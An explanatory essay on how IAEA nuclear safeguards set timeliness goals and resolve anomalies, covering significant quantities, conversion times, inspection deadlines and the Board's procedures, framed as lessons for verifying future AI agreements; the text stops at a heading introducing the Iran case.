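# Timely detection and slow resolution: IAEA timeliness goals, the long investigations in Iran and Syria, and what they imply for AI agreements

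## What nuclear safeguards promise and the stages between a violation and a response

Nuclear safeguards are the system of accounting, inspection and evaluation that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Safeguards mainly guard against diversion, in which a state moves declared material from peaceful use into weapons or unknown purposes. The IAEA plans its inspections to detect a sudden diversion in roughly the time a state would need to turn the material into weapon components, which ranges from one month to one year depending on the material. Once something looks wrong, the IAEA must still work out what happened, which has taken many years in Iran and Syria.

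People designing agreements to limit AI study this record because the IAEA has been sending out inspectors since 1962, and few other bodies have tried for so long to verify that states keep a dangerous technology within agreed limits. The record also worries them. A party that already has chips and staff might produce a prohibited AI capability within months, so an investigation lasting years could end long after the violator had benefited.

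### The treaty and the agreements under it

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and keep the right to civilian nuclear energy. The five recognized nuclear powers promise not to transfer weapons to others, and all parties promise to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. Each state without nuclear weapons must also conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which lets the IAEA verify all the nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities. The state may also adopt an Additional Protocol, under which it reports more of its nuclear work and admits inspectors to more places.

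The five nuclear-weapon states are the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China, and they accept safeguards only on material and plants they choose to offer. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, so the IAEA safeguards only particular items there. Iran and Syria both have comprehensive agreements. The IAEA (2025) counted 191 states with a safeguards agreement of some kind in force at the end of June 2025, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications during 2025, checked more than 24,000 seals and operated nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras.

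Since 1972, negotiators have drafted comprehensive safeguards agreements from a single IAEA model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 28 defines the objective of safeguards as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful activities and "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection".

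Most of those terms have a technical meaning. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device cannot be ruled out; for plutonium it is eight kilograms. "Timely" is measured against the time a state would need to make weapon components. Paragraph 28 also covers diversion "for purposes unknown", so inspectors do not have to prove that a bomb program exists. Safeguards are meant to detect cases where a significant quantity has left peaceful use and the state cannot account for it.

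The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) treats the deterrent effect of safeguards as essentially impossible to quantify, though it expects the effect to grow with the agency's ability to detect violations. Safeguards can alert other governments to a violation, but those governments have to respond. A government deciding whether to cheat would presumably consider that response as well as the risk of being caught, and paragraph 28 does not address it. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) recounts that the American, British and Canadian leaders who first called for nuclear safeguards, in November 1945, warned in the same declaration that no such system could by itself stop a nation bent on aggression from making atomic weapons.

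### Who does what

The state moves first, by declaring what it has. Its operators keep accounts for each "material balance area", a part of a plant or site where they can measure what comes in and what goes out, and the state reports changes to the IAEA within 30 days after the end of the month in which they occur. From time to time the operators also take a physical inventory. The check is then simple arithmetic:

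material unaccounted for = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships out 30. Its records show it should have 90 kilograms left, but it measures 89.8, so 0.2 kilograms are unaccounted for. This may not indicate a problem, because accounts at plants that handle powders and liquids rarely balance exactly. Whether 0.2 kilograms is a concern depends on how precise the measurements were, which is why INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to give the limits of accuracy along with the figure.

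The Secretariat, the IAEA's permanent staff, verifies and evaluates these declarations. The US Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* reports that the Secretariat had about 2,500 people around 2020, including some 270 safeguards inspectors. Inspectors compare the state's records with its reports, make their own measurements, check seals and camera footage, and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of material. Analysts at headquarters add satellite images, trade data and published research. Each year the Secretariat draws a conclusion about every state with an agreement in force. According to the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions*, it must first address any anomalies, questions or inconsistencies that its work turned up.

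The Director General heads the Secretariat and reports to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states and usually meets five times a year. Under the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board, and the Board decides whether non-compliance has occurred. A non-compliance finding is therefore a decision by governments, which have the Secretariat's technical evidence but also have alliances, trade interests and views about what a finding might lead to.

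When the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to remedy it and reports the case to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council. Under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, the Board can also report a state to the Security Council without proof of diversion if it finds that the IAEA is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". Without that rule, a state could avoid being reported by keeping inspectors away from the evidence. But the same paragraph requires the Board to give the state every reasonable opportunity to provide reassurance before acting.

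The IAEA's own penalties are mild. The Board can cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of supplied material, and the member states together can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights. Heavier penalties have to come from the Security Council, which can impose sanctions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter and, as Carlson and colleagues note, order military intervention if it judges that necessary. Each of the Council's five permanent members, which are also the five nuclear powers recognized by the NPT, can veto such a measure.

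### Declared and undeclared material

All the accounting described so far starts from what the state has told the IAEA. Undeclared nuclear material and activities are those a state was obliged to report but did not. For two decades the IAEA paid them little attention in practice. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors unusual powers in Iraq, and they uncovered an extensive secret weapons program in a country that had been under a comprehensive safeguards agreement throughout. According to an IAEA account of the episode, the system had until then focused mainly on what states declared.

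The agreements have always applied to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, whether or not the state has reported it. The Board repeated this in March 1995, saying that safeguards should verify that declarations are complete as well as correct (IAEA, 2013). The gap was in inspectors' access. On a routine inspection under INFCIRC/153, they may go only to agreed "strategic points" and look at the records. They can seek a special inspection to go elsewhere, but they must first consult the state and get its agreement, and any disagreement goes to the Board.

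The Board approved the model Additional Protocol in 1997 to make undeclared nuclear work easier to detect. A state that accepts it describes, among other things, its fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material, the buildings on its nuclear sites and its exports of certain equipment. Inspectors gain "complementary access" to look for undeclared work and resolve inconsistencies in what the state has said. For a state with only a comprehensive agreement, the Secretariat can conclude only that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities that year. If the state also has an Additional Protocol in force, and the Secretariat has finished its evaluation and found nothing, it can conclude this of *all* nuclear material. It drew this broader conclusion for 69 states in 2019.

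The IAEA's familiar timeliness goals of one month, three months and one year grew out of checks on known material at known places. The IAEA glossary ties these goals to the periodic checks that let inspectors conclude there has been no "abrupt diversion" at a facility, meaning the removal of a significant quantity from the declared inventory in a single action. At a declared facility, inspectors know what should be there, can return on a schedule, and can measure a shortage. At an undeclared site, they have no list to check against and no previous visit from which to count the days. Newer planning methods make this distinction a little less sharp, since the IAEA now analyzes whole routes to a weapon, including undeclared steps, and estimates the time available for detecting each step.

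The long investigations concerned undeclared material and facilities. In Iran, the IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations that inspectors visited in 2019 and 2020, and then spent years asking where the particles had come from. In Syria, it investigated a building that Israel had bombed in 2007, and later judged that the building was very likely a reactor Syria should have declared. Comparing the one-month goal with these many years therefore mixes the time to detect a violation with the time to resolve a case, and mixes cases of declared material with cases of undeclared activity. Any judgment that the contrast shows a failure has to account for both differences.

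### Five stages from violation to response

It helps to split the path from a breach to its consequences into five stages.

1. Violation. A state diverts declared material, or carries out nuclear work that it was obliged to report and did not. Outsiders do not yet know, and they may never learn the exact date.
2. First sign. Somebody notices something odd, such as a broken seal, a balance that will not close, uranium particles on a swipe sample or a strange building in a satellite image.
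3. Resolution of the anomaly. An anomaly is, roughly, an unusual condition that might result from diversion or misuse. The Secretariat asks the state for explanations, requests visits and takes samples until it can explain the anomaly or the Director General reports a settled judgement. The time from the first sign to that point is the resolution time, a label of convenience and not an IAEA term.
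4. Non-compliance finding. The Board of Governors decides that the state has breached its safeguards agreement.
5. Response. Other states act, alone or through the Security Council, to stop the violation, reverse it or punish it.

Many anomalies turn out to be innocent at the third stage. Real cases also depart from the order of the stages. In Iraq, the Security Council intervened before the discovery, because defeat in war had already forced the country to open up. Libya agreed in 2003 to disclose its secret program and let inspectors verify that it was gone, so very little was left to dispute when the Board made its finding in 2004. The finding and the report to the Security Council can also happen at different times. The Board made its finding on Iran in 2005 but did not report it to the Security Council until 2006.

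In North Korea's case, the investigation was fast but the response still failed. In 1992 inspectors found that the country's initial declaration of its nuclear material did not match their own results, which pointed to plutonium it had not declared. North Korea refused to clear up the discrepancies, and in 1993 the Board found it in non-compliance and reported the matter to the Security Council. The first four stages had taken about a year from the first sign, which was very quick compared with later cases. North Korea nevertheless announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, which a party may do at three months' notice, and exploded its first nuclear device in 2006.

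A timeliness goal covers only the interval in this sequence between the violation and the first sign of it, and only for an abrupt diversion of declared material. If a state takes eight kilograms of separated plutonium out of a declared store the day after inspectors leave, the goal for that material is one month, so inspectors should return and notice the shortage within about that time. The IAEA has then met its goal, even though nobody yet knows whether the plutonium is in a weapons workshop or a clerk entered the wrong container number. The goal does not limit how long the Secretariat may take to find out, how long the Board may deliberate or how soon the Security Council must act. Under the IAEA Statute, a state found in non-compliance is to remedy it "forthwith", and the Board may impose its own penalties if the state does not fully correct it "within a reasonable time", but the Statute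 sets no number of days for either.

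## Timeliness goals and the conversion times behind them

The IAEA based its timeliness goals on estimates of how much material a state would need for a first nuclear explosive device and how long it would take to turn that material into finished metal components. Physics alone does not determine either number. Technical advisers recommended values for both in 1977, and the IAEA still uses most of them in its planning.

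### Amounts and conversion times

The amounts come from a 1967 United Nations report on the effects of nuclear weapons. According to a 1983 IAEA booklet, the estimate for one device was 8 kilograms of nearly pure plutonium-239, or 25 kilograms of uranium containing more than 90% uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates. Both figures include material unavoidably lost in manufacturing, so they are larger than a critical mass, the minimum for a chain reaction. The IAEA now applies the same weights to a wider range of material. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of almost any plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is uranium with at least 20% uranium-235.

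Low enriched uranium (below 20%) and natural uranium need further processing before use in a weapon. The IAEA calls them "indirect use" material and sets a higher threshold of 75 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly what 10 tonnes of natural uranium contain. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are "direct use" material. The IAEA distinguishes irradiated direct use material, such as the plutonium in spent reactor fuel, from unirradiated material, which would take less time and effort to convert.

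Conversion time is the IAEA's estimate of how long a state would take to turn each kind of nuclear material into the metal components of a device. It assumes that the state already has all the plants it needs, has tested the processes on substitute materials and has the non-nuclear parts of the device ready. It excludes the time needed to transport the material to the plant, assemble the device and complete any later steps. In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA also assumed that the state had planned the diversion to have a high chance of making at least one device before anyone found out.

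| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium; 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 (10 tonnes if natural) | 3–12 months | One year |

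Every goal is at least as long as the longest conversion time in its row, and for metal it is about three times as long. If a state that met all the assumptions removed plutonium metal the day after an inspection, it could finish the components about three weeks before the next inspection was due. For irradiated fuel and low enriched uranium, the goal equals the longest estimated conversion time and exceeds the shortest by months.

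An example shows how the categories work. Take 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, the amount at issue in the Iranian case:

440.9 kg × 0.60 = 264.5 kg of uranium-235

264.5 kg ÷ 25 kg = about 10.6 significant quantities

The uranium is unirradiated direct-use material, so the one-month goal applies, as it would to a single significant quantity. The 10.6 significant quantities are a planning measure, not a predicted number of weapons. If the same 440.9 kilograms were enriched to only 19%, they would contain 83.8 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 1.1 significant quantities at the 75-kilogram threshold, and the goal would be one year. The inspection schedule therefore changes abruptly at 20% enrichment, although the material's properties change only gradually.

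### Why a month and not a week

The model safeguards agreement gives no numbers for "timely" or "significant". The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of technical experts that advises the IAEA, supplied them. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the American environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, traced the history in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005). After several years of work, the advisory group submitted estimates in 1977 of the significant quantity, the detection time, and the probabilities of detecting a diversion and of a false alarm. It described them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and evaluating the results, and the IAEA accepted them on those terms. The Secretariat then presented them to the Board in its report on safeguards for 1977.

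The group advised that detection time should be of the same order of magnitude as conversion time. The IAEA took this to mean a factor of one to three, so the detection time for metal could be anywhere from about a week to about a month.

In its 1983 booklet, the IAEA explained why it could not rely on complete physical inventories where conversion times are shortest. To take one, a plant that handles powders or liquids has to stop production, clean out its equipment and, ideally, put the material into a form that can be measured accurately. This often takes longer than 7 to 10 days, so a plant that had to do it that frequently would never produce anything. Four inventories a year were the practical limit, and most operators were reluctant to accept more than one or two.

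Inspectors therefore rely on partial checks in between. Spent fuel sits still in storage ponds, so in the 1980s inspectors left film cameras running there and reviewed the footage every two or three months, often enough to meet the three-month goal. Where plutonium or highly enriched uranium was moving through a plant, they took frequent partial inventories, and at some larger plants they stayed on site continuously. They sealed material that nobody was using so they wouldn't have to measure it again.

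The IAEA lengthened its timeliness goal for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium from two to three weeks in 1983 to up to four weeks in a booklet on inspections at different kinds of plant (IAEA, 1985). The agency said it had chosen the underlying values by "technico-political judgement and consensus", and that the timeliness goals also reflected the resources it had available. Between 1988 and 1995 it developed the Safeguards Criteria, a rulebook that sets how often and how thoroughly inspectors check each type of facility, with timeliness goals of one month, three months and one year.

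A timely check can still miss a loss, because inspectors usually measure only a random sample of the items. The IAEA set the required probability of detection at 20%, 50% or 90% in its Safeguards Criteria, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. If monthly checks were independent and each had a 50% chance of finding a particular loss, three in a row would all miss it one time in eight.

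The IAEA argued in 1983 that short detection times matter less than they seem to, because they guard mainly against abrupt diversion. The agency thought a state was more likely to remove small amounts over a long period, and collecting a significant quantity that way would take so long that detecting it a few weeks sooner or later would make no difference. A state that took several significant quantities at once would know that the next inventory would reveal the diversion, and it could instead leave the NPT legally at three months' notice. That reasoning is weaker for a state that wants a few weeks' head start before it withdraws openly.

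### From a maximum delay to the time available

In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA defined detection time as the maximum time that may pass between a diversion and its detection by safeguards. The glossary also listed the three timeliness goals and tied them to conversion times. By the 2022 edition, the IAEA had redefined detection time as an estimate of the "time available for detection of a step in an acquisition path". An acquisition path is a sequence of steps a state could take to obtain one significant quantity in a metallic form suitable for a weapon. The three goals no longer appear in the chapter on safeguards concepts, although the significant quantities and conversion times are the same as in 2001.

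The older definition limits how late inspectors may detect a diversion. The newer one depends on how long a given route would take a particular state. Suppose a route would take ten months, beginning with the removal of declared material and ending with two months of work at a hidden site. Inspectors would have ten months to detect the removal but only two to detect the work at the hidden site. Under the newer definition, the same material can have different detection times in different countries, because a state with fewer plants and less expertise would need longer to complete the same route.

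The IAEA now plans its inspections of each country in an internal document called a "state-level approach". Analysts first map the technically plausible paths to material for a nuclear weapon, without judging whether the government intends to follow any of them. They set an objective for each step, such as detecting the removal of spent fuel from a declared reactor, and rank the objectives. Each objective has a performance target, such as a required probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a given period. Planners choose how often inspectors visit and how much they check to meet those targets. An annual plan, also internal, sets out the schedule.

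The older goals still apply in some countries under this system. Some member governments questioned the system in 2013, and the Director General answered them in the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). Where the Secretariat has not drawn the broader conclusion about all of a country's nuclear material, the Safeguards Criteria would remain the primary basis for checking declared facilities, which keeps the three goals in use. Inspectors can come less often and check less in countries where it has drawn that conclusion. The IAEA had already allowed longer timeliness goals for those countries in 2001, and by 2014 it was applying state-level approaches in 53 of them.

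The assumptions behind conversion time explain the difference. A one-month goal makes sense if the state may have hidden plants ready to convert the material at once. When the IAEA has looked for undeclared activity and found no sign of it, inspectors have less reason to assume such plants exist, and the state would presumably need time to build them. But the Secretariat has to reconfirm the broader conclusion every year, so a state can lose the longer intervals.

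Newer techniques have also made the IAEA less dependent on fixed inspection dates to meet the goal. At the end of 2013, it was running 278 remote monitoring systems, at 123 facilities, that sent data to headquarters between visits. It had arrangements for short-notice inspections at 46 facilities and for unannounced ones at 50. Where inspectors may arrive on any day, a government that diverts material the day after they leave cannot count on having a full month before they return.

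### How often inspectors meet the goals

The Secretariat reports on its own performance in an annual Safeguards Implementation Report to the Board. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American think tank, compared the editions for 2000, 2010 and 2015 in *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017). According to the 2000 edition, the most informative of the three, inspectors fully met the timeliness goal at 309 of 352 facilities (88%) across all facility types. They did so at 155 of 182 power reactors, three of four reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from spent fuel, and all 38 conversion and fuel fabrication plants.

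"Fully met" is a demanding standard. A facility where inspectors carried out the required checks in 80% of the intervals, for example, was rated "partial", and one below 70% was rated "not met". Missing the goal is not evidence of diversion. When a facility missed it, the Secretariat looked for the cause and asked the state to correct it. The Secretariat also gave the timeliness goal less weight than the quantity goal, which concerns whether a significant quantity has gone missing over an accounting period, usually a year.

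Inspectors met the timeliness goal slightly less often than average for direct-use material. Of the 276 facilities that held it in 2000, they fully met the goal at 85%, partly met it at 7%, and did not meet it at about 8%. Only 58 of these facilities held unirradiated direct-use material, which falls under the one-month goal. FDD gives no separate timeliness rate for those 58, though inspectors fully met the quantity goal at 93% of them.

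By 2010 the IAEA had merged timeliness and quantity into a single count of facilities where it had met its objectives. The tables for that year add up to 455 of 503 facilities evaluated, or 90%. In states with a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol, the count was 67 of 77, or 87%. The 2015 edition had no such figures. FDD attributes part of the change to the move toward state-level planning, but objects that the IAEA still set minimum goals for timeliness and quantity and could have kept reporting the results. Particular lapses still become known when the Director General reports them to the Board, as with the missed monthly checks in Iran.

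### Cochran's criticism of the numbers

Cochran argued in 2005 that the IAEA's timeliness goals are too long by its own estimates of conversion time. He accepted the estimate of 7 to 10 days for metal. In support, he cited Los Alamos, which by his reconstruction made the last uranium components for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He was puzzled that the IAEA still set a goal of one month. He thought one week was realistic for compounds and three weeks was too long, and for low enriched uranium he accepted an estimate of three months but rejected twelve. He wanted each goal set at the low end of the conversion time, which for plutonium and highly enriched uranium would mean about 52 checks a year instead of 12.

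Cochran also considered the significant quantities for direct-use material about eight times too high, citing earlier work by his organization. If he is right, inspectors could meet every goal and still overlook enough material for a weapon. The IAEA had conceded in 1983 that the established nuclear powers could build a weapon with significantly less material, but it treated their techniques as special cases it did not need to plan for. The dispute therefore depends largely on how skilled a state building its first device would be, and the spread of technical knowledge since 1967 supports Cochran's view.

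Lower thresholds would be hard to enforce, however. The IAEA estimated measurement uncertainty at around 1% of the material in plants that handle powders, liquids and gases, which at a large plant can already exceed one significant quantity. If the threshold were one-eighth the size, accounting alone would be too imprecise to detect a diversion of that amount at many smaller plants as well.

The IAEA had addressed the timing objection two decades before Cochran wrote, explaining that the figures are guidelines for planning inspections with limited staff and money. In its 1985 booklet, the IAEA asked readers not to treat a facility's inspection goal as a failure of safeguards if it is looser than the guideline, since looser checks still have some chance of catching a smaller or faster diversion. Cochran observed that tight resources and resistance from member countries kept inspections less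 frequent than even the existing goals required, so a weekly goal would probably have gone unmet at most plants.

This explains why the goal is a month, but Cochran's point about metal still holds. Monthly checks cannot guarantee detection before a state that has made every preparation finishes the components. They are more useful against a state that still has to build a plant or test a process. The IAEA's figures do not include an estimate of how many states are in either position.

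Cochran did not think faster inspection would be enough, partly because even a goal equal to the conversion time would leave no time for diplomacy. He proposed that states without nuclear weapons should not hold a significant quantity of unirradiated direct-use material, and should not operate enrichment plants or any reprocessing plant of pilot scale or larger. Inspectors would then mostly watch material that takes months to convert, for which the time between inspections is closer to the conversion time. But Germany, the Netherlands and Japan already had such plants when he wrote, and the NPT does not forbid them.

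## What an anomaly is and which deadlines govern its resolution

Timeliness goals cover the period until inspectors notice that something is wrong. The IAEA's Statute, the safeguards agreements and the Additional Protocol govern what happens next. They set deadlines for the IAEA to tell a state what inspectors did and found, but none for the state to explain itself or for the Board to decide.

### Four terms for a problem

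The IAEA's 2022 glossary has several overlapping terms for problems that inspectors and analysts find. The broadest, "safeguards implementation issue", means anything that needs clarification or follow-up. The Secretariat decides whether an issue may be an anomaly by assessing how much it affects the Secretariat's ability to draw a conclusion about the state.

A "discrepancy" is a mismatch within the operator's records, or between those records and the state's reports or what inspectors see and their cameras record. For example, the operator's records might list 40 drums of uranium oxide when inspectors count 39. A clerk may have entered one drum twice, but if nobody can explain the difference, the IAEA may determine that declared material is missing. The glossary classes a discrepancy as a possible anomaly when it involves a significant difference in the inventory.

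An "anomaly" can be an unusual condition that might result from diversion or from misuse of safeguarded items, such as signs that someone has tampered with a camera. It can also be any other issue that keeps the IAEA from drawing its conclusion about the state. This second category may include a refusal to let inspectors into a place they have a right to visit, or a question that follow-up work has failed to resolve. The glossary also includes failure to attain a safeguards objective "regardless of the reason", which would presumably cover a war that kept inspectors away, so an anomaly need not be evidence of diversion or bad faith.

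The phrase "question or inconsistency" comes from the Additional Protocol and refers to doubts about whether the information a state has supplied under the protocol is correct and complete. For example, if a state declares no research on enrichment but its engineers have published a paper describing some, the IAEA could raise that as an inconsistency.

In 1996, during the negotiation of the Model Additional Protocol, South Korea proposed that the IAEA be allowed to request samples at places where a state had declared no nuclear material only if the question behind the request arose from the state's own information and from earlier visits under the protocol. The Secretariat objected that this would exclude published sources, and no other country supported the proposal. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010),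 which reconstructs the negotiation from the meeting records, concludes that a question may therefore rest on any information available to the IAEA.

The IAEA has also handled discrepancies and questions through separate procedures. *Unifying Questions, Inconsistencies, Discrepancies, and Anomalies* (Moran and Cooley, 2017), by two specialists at the Y-12 nuclear complex in Tennessee, described one process for discrepancies and anomalies, which come from material accounting, and another for questions and inconsistencies, which come from wider information about the country. The two processes assess similar types of information differently, although their results feed into the same evaluation of the state. A shortage at a plant and a suspicious purchase by the plant's owner could therefore go through different procedures even if they were parts of one scheme. The paper recommended merging the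 two processes and reconsidered the definition of an anomaly to suit evaluation of the state as a whole.

The 2022 glossary lists an unresolved question as a possible anomaly, but the protocol has its own rules for how the IAEA pursues and reports on questions.

The glossary states that it has no legal status, so none of these labels has legal force, and calling something an anomaly doesn't put a state in breach. *Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution*, which Pacific Northwest Laboratory wrote for a program of technical assistance to the agency, notes that anomalies normally have innocent causes. The resolution process is meant to work out which ones matter.

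### The deadlines that exist

| Step | Time limit | Binds |
|---|---|---|
| Report on a material balance | 30 days after the physical inventory | State |
| Statement on the results of an inspection | Usually 60 days after the inspection | IAEA |
| Statement on activities under the Additional Protocol | 60 days after the activities | IAEA |
| Results of work on a question or inconsistency | 30 days after the IAEA has established them | IAEA |
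| The state's explanation | None | – |
| Notice before a visit under the Additional Protocol | At least 24 hours; two hours or less in some cases | IAEA |
| The Secretariat's judgement on a single question | None | – |
| The Board's decision | None | – |

Accounting for declared material has the fullest set of deadlines. If a plant takes its physical inventory on 10 March, the state must send its report to the IAEA by 9 April. If inspectors verify the inventory that same month, the IAEA usually has until 30 May, less than three months after the inventory, to give the state its conclusions, including the amount of material unaccounted for. If a state believes it may have lost more than an agreed amount, it must file a special report "without delay".

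The IAEA also checks whether the nuclear material one country reports shipping matches what another reports receiving. Every three months it sends each state a list of unmatched transfers, leaving out amounts below about 0.002 significant quantities (16 grams for plutonium). Twice a year it sends each state a statement of how late its accounting reports have been, which doesn't cover answers to the IAEA's questions.

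In its 60-day statement on an inspection, the IAEA must list any discrepancies and report whether it has resolved them. The statement is preliminary because evaluation may still be under way. Inspectors can therefore meet this deadline while a problem remains open.

### From a swipe to a laboratory result

A made-up case shows how the steps fit together for undeclared material. Inspectors visit a nuclear site in a state with an Additional Protocol and take swipe samples from the shelves of a storeroom where the state says nobody has ever kept nuclear material.

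The IAEA Bulletin's 2022 issue, *Safeguards*, describes how such a sample is collected and analyzed. Inspectors first swipe their own clothing so that analysts can recognize particles the inspectors brought with them. They then work in pairs, one handling the dirty cloths and the other the equipment. The receiving laboratory replaces the labels with codes and screens the cloths for radioactivity, and analysts assign at least two laboratories to study them in detail. In 2021 the IAEA collected more than 470 environmental samples, and 16 outside laboratories analyzed about 80% of them.

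The laboratories use two main methods. For bulk analysis, they dissolve the whole cloth and measure how much uranium and plutonium it holds, along with the average mix of isotopes. This takes an average of three to four weeks per sample. For particle analysis, they vacuum microscopic particles off the cloth and measure them individually, usually in a few days. Particle analysis is often the better test of a state's account. A speck of highly enriched uranium among many specks of natural uranium might hardly change the average, but it would contradict a claim that only natural uranium had ever been in the room.

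Transport, screening and interpretation add to these times. If they added four weeks to a four-week bulk analysis, and the IAEA then took its full 30 days to pass on the result, the state would receive it 86 days after the visit. Even three such rounds, one after another, would take less than nine months, so laboratory work alone is unlikely to explain an investigation that lasts for years.

The 30-day limit, however, starts only when the IAEA has established the result, and the protocol doesn't limit how long that may take. If the two laboratories disagree or the analysts want another sample, the 30 days have not yet begun.

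States can check the IAEA's findings by testing their own samples. During the protocol's negotiation, Algeria proposed that inspectors take three samples each time, one for the IAEA, one for the state and one as a control. The Secretariat replied that this was already the procedure. The control is kept in case another sample becomes contaminated or the two sides interpret the results differently. It makes the evidence more credible, but a dispute over the findings can also take time.

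### The state's answer

In the made-up case, the laboratories find particles of enriched uranium, and the Secretariat asks the state where they came from. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, requires a state to clarify its reports on request, and the model Additional Protocol extends this duty to information the state supplies under the protocol. Neither text sets a deadline for the reply, though the protocol gives a state 60 days to answer a much simpler request, to confirm that it imported certain nuclear equipment.

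The protocol also requires the IAEA to give a state the chance to clarify a question before requesting access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. In every case, the IAEA must give the state that chance before drawing any conclusion. Since the protocol doesn't require the state to answer, a state should not be able to prevent a conclusion forever by staying silent. But the protocol doesn't say how long the IAEA must wait for an answer.

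A state that keeps offering new explanations may be harder to deal with than a silent one. John Carlson, a safeguards specialist at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, argues in *Reflections on the meaning of "diversion" and "non-compliance"* (2022) that the IAEA must seriously investigate a reasonable explanation before it draws a negative conclusion. If a state first blames a contaminated delivery truck and later a batch of second-hand pumps, the Secretariat may have to check each account against documents and new samples. A government could therefore gain time by offering its explanations one by one.

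An honest government may also need time. INFCIRC/153 requires operators to keep their nuclear material records for only five years. If the particles date from work done two decades earlier, the operator may have lawfully discarded the records that would have explained them. A short deadline would therefore catch some honest states that are still searching for evidence, along with some that are stalling.

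### Further access and sampling

Suppose the state says the uranium came in on old pumps it had kept in a warehouse elsewhere in the country. The warehouse isn't on any list the state has given the IAEA. Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA can ask to take environmental samples there with at least 24 hours' written notice. For a place on a nuclear site that inspectors are already visiting, it can cut the notice to two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances. Under a comprehensive agreement, notice for a routine inspection is at least 24 hours at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week at most other places. The IAEA can also carry out some routine inspections without notice.

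These periods are the minimum notice the IAEA must give the state before inspectors arrive. Short notice leaves little time to clean a building, but it does not guarantee that the state will grant access. If the state is "unable" to provide access to the warehouse, it must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the IAEA without delay at adjacent locations or by other means. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, that qualification came from concerns about what national constitutions would allow.

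The order of inspection steps at the warehouse also adds delay. On the first visit, inspectors may only collect samples. If the results do not resolve the question, they may then look around and use radiation detectors. Unless the state offers more access, inspectors must wait for at least one round of laboratory analysis before they can properly examine the building.

If access under the protocol isn't enough, or the state never accepted a protocol, the IAEA can seek a special inspection. If the state disagrees, the dispute can go to arbitration as well as to the Board. Each side has 30 days to name an arbitrator, and those two have another 30 days to choose a chair. If an appointment isn't made in time, either side can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to make it. The tribunal has no deadline for its ruling.

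Under paragraph 18 of INFCIRC/153, the Board can call on a state to act without delay, even while a dispute is pending before the tribunal. It must first decide that the action is "essential and urgent" for verifying that there has been no diversion. This is the closest thing in the agreement to an emergency procedure, but the paragraph gives no number of days for the Board's decision or the state's compliance.

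### The Secretariat's judgement and the Board's decision

In Vienna, a State Evaluation Group of inspectors, analysts and other specialists compares the samples, the state's explanations and everything else the IAEA knows about the country. Internal committees review the group's findings. The Secretariat can return to an open question each year, when it draws its conclusion about the state, but it doesn't have to settle the question then. The question can affect that year's conclusion and remain open the following year.

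The standard of proof affects how long this takes. Carlson describes the usual standard in international fact-finding as the balance of probabilities, meaning that diversion must be more likely than not. The Board cannot infer diversion merely because it doesn't know what a state used the material for. It also has no agreed definition of non-compliance, although the IAEA has reported six countries for it. Carlson accepts that this may give the Board useful flexibility, but thinks it could damage the system's credibility and wants the IAEA and its members to reach a common understanding.

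Under the IAEA's Statute, if inspectors report non-compliance, the Director General must "thereupon" pass the report to the Board. The word suggests speed, but only after the inspectors have reached their conclusion. The Statute doesn't say how soon the Board must then decide.

When the facts remain unclear, the Board can still report a state under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153. According to a review of the negotiations that Carlson cites, the drafters meant the paragraph for cases where the Board cannot make a definitive finding of non-compliance. The state cannot take the Board's decision to arbitration. But the Board must first give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it, and the paragraph sets no limit on these opportunities. In the storeroom case, the government could offer a new document on the eve of a vote and ask for another meeting to discuss it. The Board would then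 have to decide whether the government had already had enough opportunities.

The phrase "within a reasonable time" in Article XII.C of the Statute covers only the state's corrective action after a finding, so it sets no limit on the investigation either. The Board can report the state to the Security Council before that time ends, because the finding itself triggers the duty to report.

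## Iran: unexplained uranium traces and a stockpile unverified since June 2025

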